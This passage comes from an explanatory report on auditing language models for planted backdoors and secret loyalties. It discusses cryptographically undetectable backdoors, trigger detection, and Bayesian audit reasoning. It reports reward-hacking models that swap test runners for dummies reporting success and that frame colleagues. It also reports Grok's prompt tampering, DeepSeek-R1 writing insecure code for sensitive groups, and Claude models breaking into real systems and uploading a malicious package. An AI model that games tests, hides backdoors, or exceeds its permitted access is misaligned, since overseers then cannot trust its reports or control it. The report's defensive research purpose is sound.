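One reply is that this evidence comes from models that were already selected for precision. Attackers repair or discard models with visible faults, and researchers usually do the same before they publish, so the finished models can look precise however often training went wrong. Lamerton and Roger's uncorrected model misgeneralised, and their main models were precise partly because the two researchers had anticipated the problem. Jang and colleagues likewise needed many iterations to build models that underperformed only where intended.

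Filtering weakens Banerjee's evidence but not necessarily the conclusion. If attackers can keep trying until a model passes their tests, misgeneralisation will only delay them. Misgeneralisation matters more for an insider who gets a single chance to interfere with a training run. It may also matter more for broad loyalties, because the published successes involve fairly narrow behaviour.

Whether the attacker succeeded at the first attempt or the fiftieth makes little difference to an auditor who has only the finished model. If the auditor can also see the company's records, the number of attempts could matter a great deal, because fifty attempts leave more evidence than one. Researchers could help to show how much it matters by reporting how many attempts they made and what went wrong in each.

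### Rerunning a known attack

Banerjee also suggests that a defender with at least the attacker's skill and computing power could repeat a known attack. The defender would plant loyalties by the same procedure, compare the resulting models with clean ones, and look for a signature that the tampered models share. Banerjee says such a signature might exist but does not claim that it is likely. Defenders cannot do this for accidental misalignment, because there is no attacker's procedure to copy.

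Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result about triggers. Suppose the attacker has a set of inputs with labels showing which of them contain the trigger, and that information about the trigger enters training only through those labels. Training produces a model that delivers the payload on triggered inputs and behaves normally on others. That model is itself a classifier for the trigger:

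h(x) = 1 if the model delivers the payload on input x, and 0 if it does not

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and get an equally good classifier. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a trigger too complex for any defender to learn, because the attacker's own training would also fail to learn it.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number at a secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attackers'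 models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule, so that backdoor was useless to the attacker as well.

Labelled examples are hard for a defender to get, because an auditor who has never seen the trigger has none. Kaneko obtained substitutes by running an existing trigger search on the backdoored models. This worked for triggers that required up to eight strings at once, though the longer combinations needed about three times as much data. It usually failed with ten strings. The search also started from the known payload, which an auditor may not have. The theorem is about learning the trigger, so it does not provide a test for whether a model has a backdoor.

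Rerunning attacks is weakest against methods the defender does not know. Even among known backdoors, signatures transfer imperfectly, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with their sparse-feature classifier. If a defender finds no signature, that is evidence only against the attacks the defender has rehearsed and very similar ones.

### Backdoors built without training

An attacker who can write a model's weights directly does not have to train it to respond to a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors of this kind are undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power. The paper gives two constructions for classifiers, both of which rely on cryptographic assumptions.

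One construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the altered classifier changes its answer; otherwise it gives the original one. An auditor who can only send inputs cannot feasibly find any input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

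An auditor with the weights might still notice the machinery that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. Their other construction withstands inspection of both the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that classifies an input x by

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The computer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker runs the training honestly but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding a secret key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term changes sign, and the classifier's answer flips. Distinguishing the doctored numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers assume are infeasible.

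Backdoors like these need not leave the traces that trained ones do. False triggers and emergent misalignment arise because a model may learn the wrong rule from its training examples. A signature check encodes the rule exactly. It rejects near misses, and the original classifier handles every input that fails the check, so benchmark scores do not change. The attacker can also prove in advance that the construction will work, and so avoid failed runs and repeated tests.

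The theorems do not show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. The white-box result covers networks with one hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also think that data poisoning probably cannot produce a backdoor this well hidden, because existing statistical methods can detect the poisoning. No one has extended either construction to a payload as open-ended as a secret loyalty. An attacker would presumably still have to train the payload, which could misgeneralise once triggered.

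Further training provably need not remove the signature version of the backdoor. An attacker can convert any network into one of similar size, with the same outputs, whose weights don't change under gradient descent. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a network might become suspicious when its weights stayed the same.

### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems concern an auditor who inspects a model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked whether a defender could instead recognise the trigger when someone uses it. They studied a game:

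1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that differs from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the set of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension measures how flexible the set is by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

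In the winning strategy, the defender trains several new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers. These samples will probably miss the rare inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer, so the new functions resemble the original. The defender takes a majority vote among them and raises the alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's answer on the input in question. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and the strategy fails at most about 1.5% of the time.

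A rarer trigger helps the defender because the samples are less likely to include it and the backdoored function stands out more as an exception. However, a neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work. For a 7-billion-parameter model, ε would have to be far below one in seven billion for the guarantee to apply, although learning often works better in practice than such bounds suggest.

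The trigger in this game is also drawn at random, whereas a real attacker would choose it. Christiano and colleagues needed this restriction because, if the attacker could choose the trigger, the ordinary and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender would generally do no better than guessing.

With realistic limits on computing time, the answer depends on the kind of function. If a defender can learn the functions efficiently, the same strategy works efficiently too. Some functions, such as decision trees, allow an even quicker defence. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random input has only a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of reaching an endpoint k questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore involves an unusually deep endpoint, so the defender can check how many questions the suspicious input passed through.

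No efficient defence exists for general circuits of reasonable size, which can compute about as much as neural networks can. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, along with a form of obfuscation that rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker uses this obfuscation to hide a change in the circuit's output on a single input. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such exact obfuscation, but ARC points out that trained networks are already hard to understand in a less formal sense.

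A defender can also try to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to many copies of an input and averaging the model's answers, which works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes. An attacker can get round this by planting the backdoor across the whole neighbourhood of an input (MIT lecture notes, 2026). Even when averaging protects the user, it doesn't show the auditor whether anyone tampered with the model.

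The obfuscated backdoor's one weakness is that the attacker builds it with a secret key, and a defender who had that key could easily recognise the trigger. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) concludes that defenders should examine the training data and watch the model during training, to catch a backdoor as it enters. For the backdoor hidden in random numbers, the attacker tampers with neither the training data nor the training procedure, so the defender has to check where the numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them, or that the company training the model prove that it drew them fairly.

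## How much a suspicious result proves

A trace shows that training changed a model in an unusual way, but not that anyone intended the change. Before blaming an attacker, the auditor has to ask how often training without an attacker produces the same result.

### Misconduct without an attacker

Reward hacking can produce a suspicious result even when nobody has planted anything, because a model that learns to cheat in training sometimes misbehaves elsewhere too. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from the company's real training environments. To help the models find ways to cheat, they described the hacks in the prompt or first trained the models on invented documents about them. The models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work in separate tests, although nobody had rewarded them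 for either.

Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misconduct from chat-like tests. But Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. If a model behaves well in conversation but badly when it has tools, an auditor could easily conclude, wrongly, that it has a planted backdoor.

The UK AI Security Institute partly replicated this result in 2026 with open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. The coding problems had three known hacks, one of which made a program exit early so that the grader counted it as a success. After training on about 70,000 invented documents about the hacks, both Olmo models learned to cheat during RL, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The team then gave the models six misconduct tests, one of which tested whether the model would frame a colleague.

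| Model and training run | Misconduct, average of six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo, 7 billion, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo, 32 billion, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo, 32 billion, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

The two runs of each model differed only in their random seed. The team also trained comparison models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled. The larger Olmo model behaved significantly worse than its comparison model. The result for the smaller one was less clear, because its comparison model had also shifted slightly towards misconduct. In two of the four models, the invented documents alone increased misconduct before any RL.

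The choice of judge also mattered, because an unreliable judge can make a model that is only damaged look malicious. The judges from Anthropic's study had sometimes marked gibberish, confusion and evasive replies from the open models as misconduct, so the team replaced them with a stricter one.

Another experiment in 2026 found plenty of cheating but almost no wider misconduct. The researchers trained the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on a more varied set of coding tasks, without telling the models about any hacks. Both learned to cheat, and both also cheated more often on some unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet scores on Anthropic's six misconduct tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi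 had sometimes failed before training.

Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples, so they were capable of it. The researchers suspect that RL taught the models a set of tricks without changing their general character, but could not rule out that the RL training was too weak or too narrow.

Even without tampering, training on flawed rewards can lead to anything from cheating alone to framing a colleague in most trials. If the suspect model was trained with reinforcement learning, the auditor should include some control models trained on rewards that can be hacked. Otherwise, ordinary reward hacking would look like tampering.

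Even a working trigger can arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an inoculation prompt saying it was supposed to do so. When they later repeated the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. For a version trained on examples the model had written itself, the rate was 11.6%, and it fell to zero under a similar but harmless prompt. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its Claude models. An auditor who found such a phrase would have a trigger and a payload, but both would have come from an attempt to make the model safer.

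### An audit in numbers

How much a positive test result proves depends on how rare tampering is. These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose attackers have tampered with one model in 1,000. A first test flags 80% of the tampered models and 1% of the clean ones. An independent second test flags 60% of the tampered models and 5% of the clean ones. The table starts with 100,000 models.

| Models remaining | Tampered | Clean | Share tampered |
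|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Positive on the first test | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| Positive on both tests | 48 | 50 | 49% |
| Positive on the first test, if attackers prepared for it | 5 | 999 | 0.5% |
| Positive on both tests, if attackers prepared for the first | 3 | 50 | 6% |

A positive result on the first test makes tampering about 74 times as likely as before, but about 93% of the flagged models are still clean. A positive result on the second test raises the probability of tampering to about 50%.

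The last two rows assume that the attackers knew about the first test and adjusted their models until it caught only 5% of them. Two positive results then mean only a 6% chance of tampering. If half the attackers had prepared and half had not, the chance would be 34%.

The same calculation works with odds:

odds of tampering after a positive test = odds before × (share of tampered models flagged / share of clean models flagged)

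A positive result on the first test multiplies the odds that a model has planted behaviour by 80, or by only 5 against prepared attackers. A positive result on the second multiplies them by 12. If the odds start at 1 to 999 and the attackers are unprepared, two positive results raise them to 80 × 12 / 999, or about 0.96, which is a probability of 49%.

How much a positive first test proves depends heavily on the share of real models that attackers have tampered with, which nobody knows. A positive result would mean a 45% chance of tampering if that share were one in 100, but less than 1% if it were one in 10,000. Other evidence, such as an unexplained login to the training system, can justify a different starting estimate for a particular model.

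The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Researchers often measure it on only a few clean models, and sometimes on models that nobody has fine-tuned. If benign fine-tuning raised the rate from 1% to 5%, the chance of tampering after a positive first test would fall from 7% to 1.6%.

Attackers' preparation also weakens a negative result. A model that passes the original first test has about a 0.02% chance of having been tampered with, down from about 0.1% before the test. If attackers have prepared for the test, the chance after a pass is still almost 0.1%, so the auditor learns very little from it.

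### When the tests are not independent

The 49% figure assumes that clean models that fail the first test are no more likely than other clean models to fail the second. This is often unrealistic, because a single innocent cause can make a clean model fail several tests. For example, heavy fine-tuning with no malicious intent can lower benchmark scores, weaken refusals and move the weights further from the base model's.

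Suppose half of the 999 clean models that failed the first test also fail the second. That leaves 48 tampered models and about 500 clean ones, so a model that fails both tests has a 9% chance of having been tampered with. The second test has added almost nothing, even though its false-alarm rate across all clean models could be 5%.

Tests can also miss the same tampered models. If the two tests were independent, 8 of the 100 tampered models would pass both, but if the second caught only models that the first had already caught, 20 would. The auditor should therefore choose tests that fail for different reasons. A drop in refusals and a jailbreak test provide much the same evidence, whereas an unexplained entry in the training data has different innocent causes.

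Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, a clean model has an 18% chance of failing at least one. An auditor who reports only the failed test makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Grok's off-topic replies

For several hours in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked Grok about a player's statistics. From outside, this looked much like a planted behaviour appearing in the wrong places.

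xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a company places before each conversation, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its code review, and promised further checks on employees who edit the prompt. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

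If xAI's account is right, somebody deliberately tampered with Grok's prompt but not its training. Comparing the model's weights before and after would have shown no difference, while a record of prompt changes could have shown what changed and when. The person presumably wanted Grok to take a position on South Africa, but the most visible effect, that Grok did so even in answers about baseball, was probably an accident.

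### Grok and Elon Musk's views

Grok's searches for Musk's opinions two months later had a different origin. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

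Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk's views. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok produced a long comparison of both sides. Willison therefore guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views because it could identify who had made it, and xAI later gave much the same explanation.

This evidence favours an accident, because Grok searched openly and the behaviour depended on being asked for its own opinion. It is not conclusive, because a model may print its prompt incompletely and xAI had an interest in an innocent explanation. Willison reported that xAI responded by adding an instruction that Grok's answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Such an instruction can suppress a behaviour without changing the weights, so an auditor would have to test the model without the instruction to find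 out whether the behaviour remained.

A behaviour can look more sinister in a summary. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues for more research on secret loyalties partly because a deployed model was found to "systematically consult a specific individual's views". This evidently refers to Grok 4, in which nobody is known to have planted a loyalty.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

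The DeepSeek case is harder to resolve. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, who or what the code was for. Without any such detail, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. Mentions of the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

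CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the result. The model also refused 45% of requests made on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

The statistical evidence for the Tibet example is modest. CrowdStrike collected 250 programs for each wording, so the difference of 8 percentage points is only about 2.2 standard errors if the replies were independent. CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings, and at the usual 5% threshold about six would appear to matter by chance even if none did. CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. However, chance alone is unlikely to explain why several subjects sensitive to the Chinese government stood out.

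gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, reports a failed replication, but warns that the team's own approach may have been the reason. A later study by the consultancy Booz Allen reported vulnerable code from three of four Chinese models, especially when the user appeared to work for the US government. However, the models refused so often that the researchers could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs. With five models and 27 trigger conditions, that leaves an average of fewer than eight scored runs for each combination.

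If the effect is real, it has several possible causes. CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned to associate certain groups with negative behaviour in general. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. The effect would then be a form of emergent misalignment, in which training meant to change political content unintentionally affected code. The Decoder also mentions rules that tell the model to give some groups weaker answers, and a shortage of good programming examples from regions such as Tibet. An auditor could test the last explanation with places that appear just as rarely in code but are not politically sensitive.

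A 2025 policy brief from FDD, a Washington think tank, presented CrowdStrike's finding as a sign of the threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". CrowdStrike's results do not show that anyone intended the code to be insecure, and its own explanation suggests that nobody did.

The result can also depend on who hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 differed significantly from a set of mostly Western models, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version stood out on American political topics. A result obtained under one host's settings may therefore not apply to every copy of a model with the same name.

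### The attacks that become known

Known cases are a biased sample of attacks. Suppose audits catch 80% of 50 careless attackers and 5% of 50 careful ones. They would find about 40 careless attacks and two or three careful ones. Anyone studying the known cases would conclude that about 94% of attackers are careless, when only half are. A test that catches nearly all the known cases could still miss most of the undetected ones.

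The documented cases also overrepresent attackers who want publicity. Pliny's poisoning of DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few real cases on record, and Banerjee and Aarne cite an account of it that Pliny co-wrote. An attacker who wanted to keep control of a model would have no reason to publish such an account.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from models that researchers tampered with themselves. Because they know what they planted, they can measure detection, but they usually choose behaviours that are quick to train and easy to score. Their models can also be harder to audit than a clumsy attacker's, as with the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted. The detection rates therefore apply to the attacks researchers built, and nobody knows how closely those resemble real ones.

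### From a cheap test to a forensic review

An auditor can begin with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones only when the results justify it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* proposes a similar order for detecting secret loyalties, starting with general checks for anomalies and then testing for loyalty to particular principals. The results of each step should also determine how far the auditor may go in restricting the model or accusing someone.

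| Step | What the auditor does | What a suspicious result justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the behaviour | Repeat it several times, record the system prompt, host and model version, then try other settings | Saving all logs. If the behaviour depends on the prompt or host, checking who changed them. Otherwise, going to step 2. |
| 2. Run standard tests | Compare the suspect with several control models, including some that trained on rewards a model can hack | Keeping the model out of sensitive work while testing continues |
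| 3. Search for triggers and loyalties | Vary the suspicious inputs, and compare how the model treats different principals | Limiting or monitoring copies already in use, and asking the developer for an explanation and for the weights |
| 4. Examine the weights | Compare the suspect with its base model and with controls | Requesting the training records, and withdrawing the model from work where a payload could do serious harm |
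| 5. Review the training records | Look for the data or reward that caused the behaviour, and for who introduced it | Retraining without the cause. Accusing someone only if the records also show who made the change and that they intended its effect. |

Saving the logs comes first because it costs little and because an insider may be able to delete them later.

Pausing a model to protect users requires less certainty than accusing someone of tampering with it. If p is the probability of tampering, L the loss from using a tampered model and C the cost of a pause, pausing is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. At the 7% from the first illustrative test, pausing is worthwhile if the possible loss is more than about 14 times the cost of the pause. That could easily be true of a model that controls industrial equipment, but 7% would be a poor reason to accuse an employee.

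For the final step, a company needs both a tamper-proof copy of its training data and other records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording every change to the data, which model wrote any artificial examples, and who approved each release. An investigator can then trace a suspicious document to its source. Ideally, the investigator would also repeat the training without that document and see whether the behaviour disappears. But training usually cannot be repeated exactly, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that this can make foul play hard to rule out.

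A company may find no clear cause even when it investigates itself. In 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation.

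Anthropic first concluded that the models had believed this. After further experiments, it decided that the models had been too quick to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and said it should have relied less on their stated beliefs. Its initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts had also missed one of the incidents. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

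Anthropic also searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of this biased reasoning. It found examples in records of RL training, but they had not become more common during training. It could not identify a definitive cause, and it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. When a review ends this way, the company has good reason to restrict or retrain the model, but no basis for accusing anyone of tampering.
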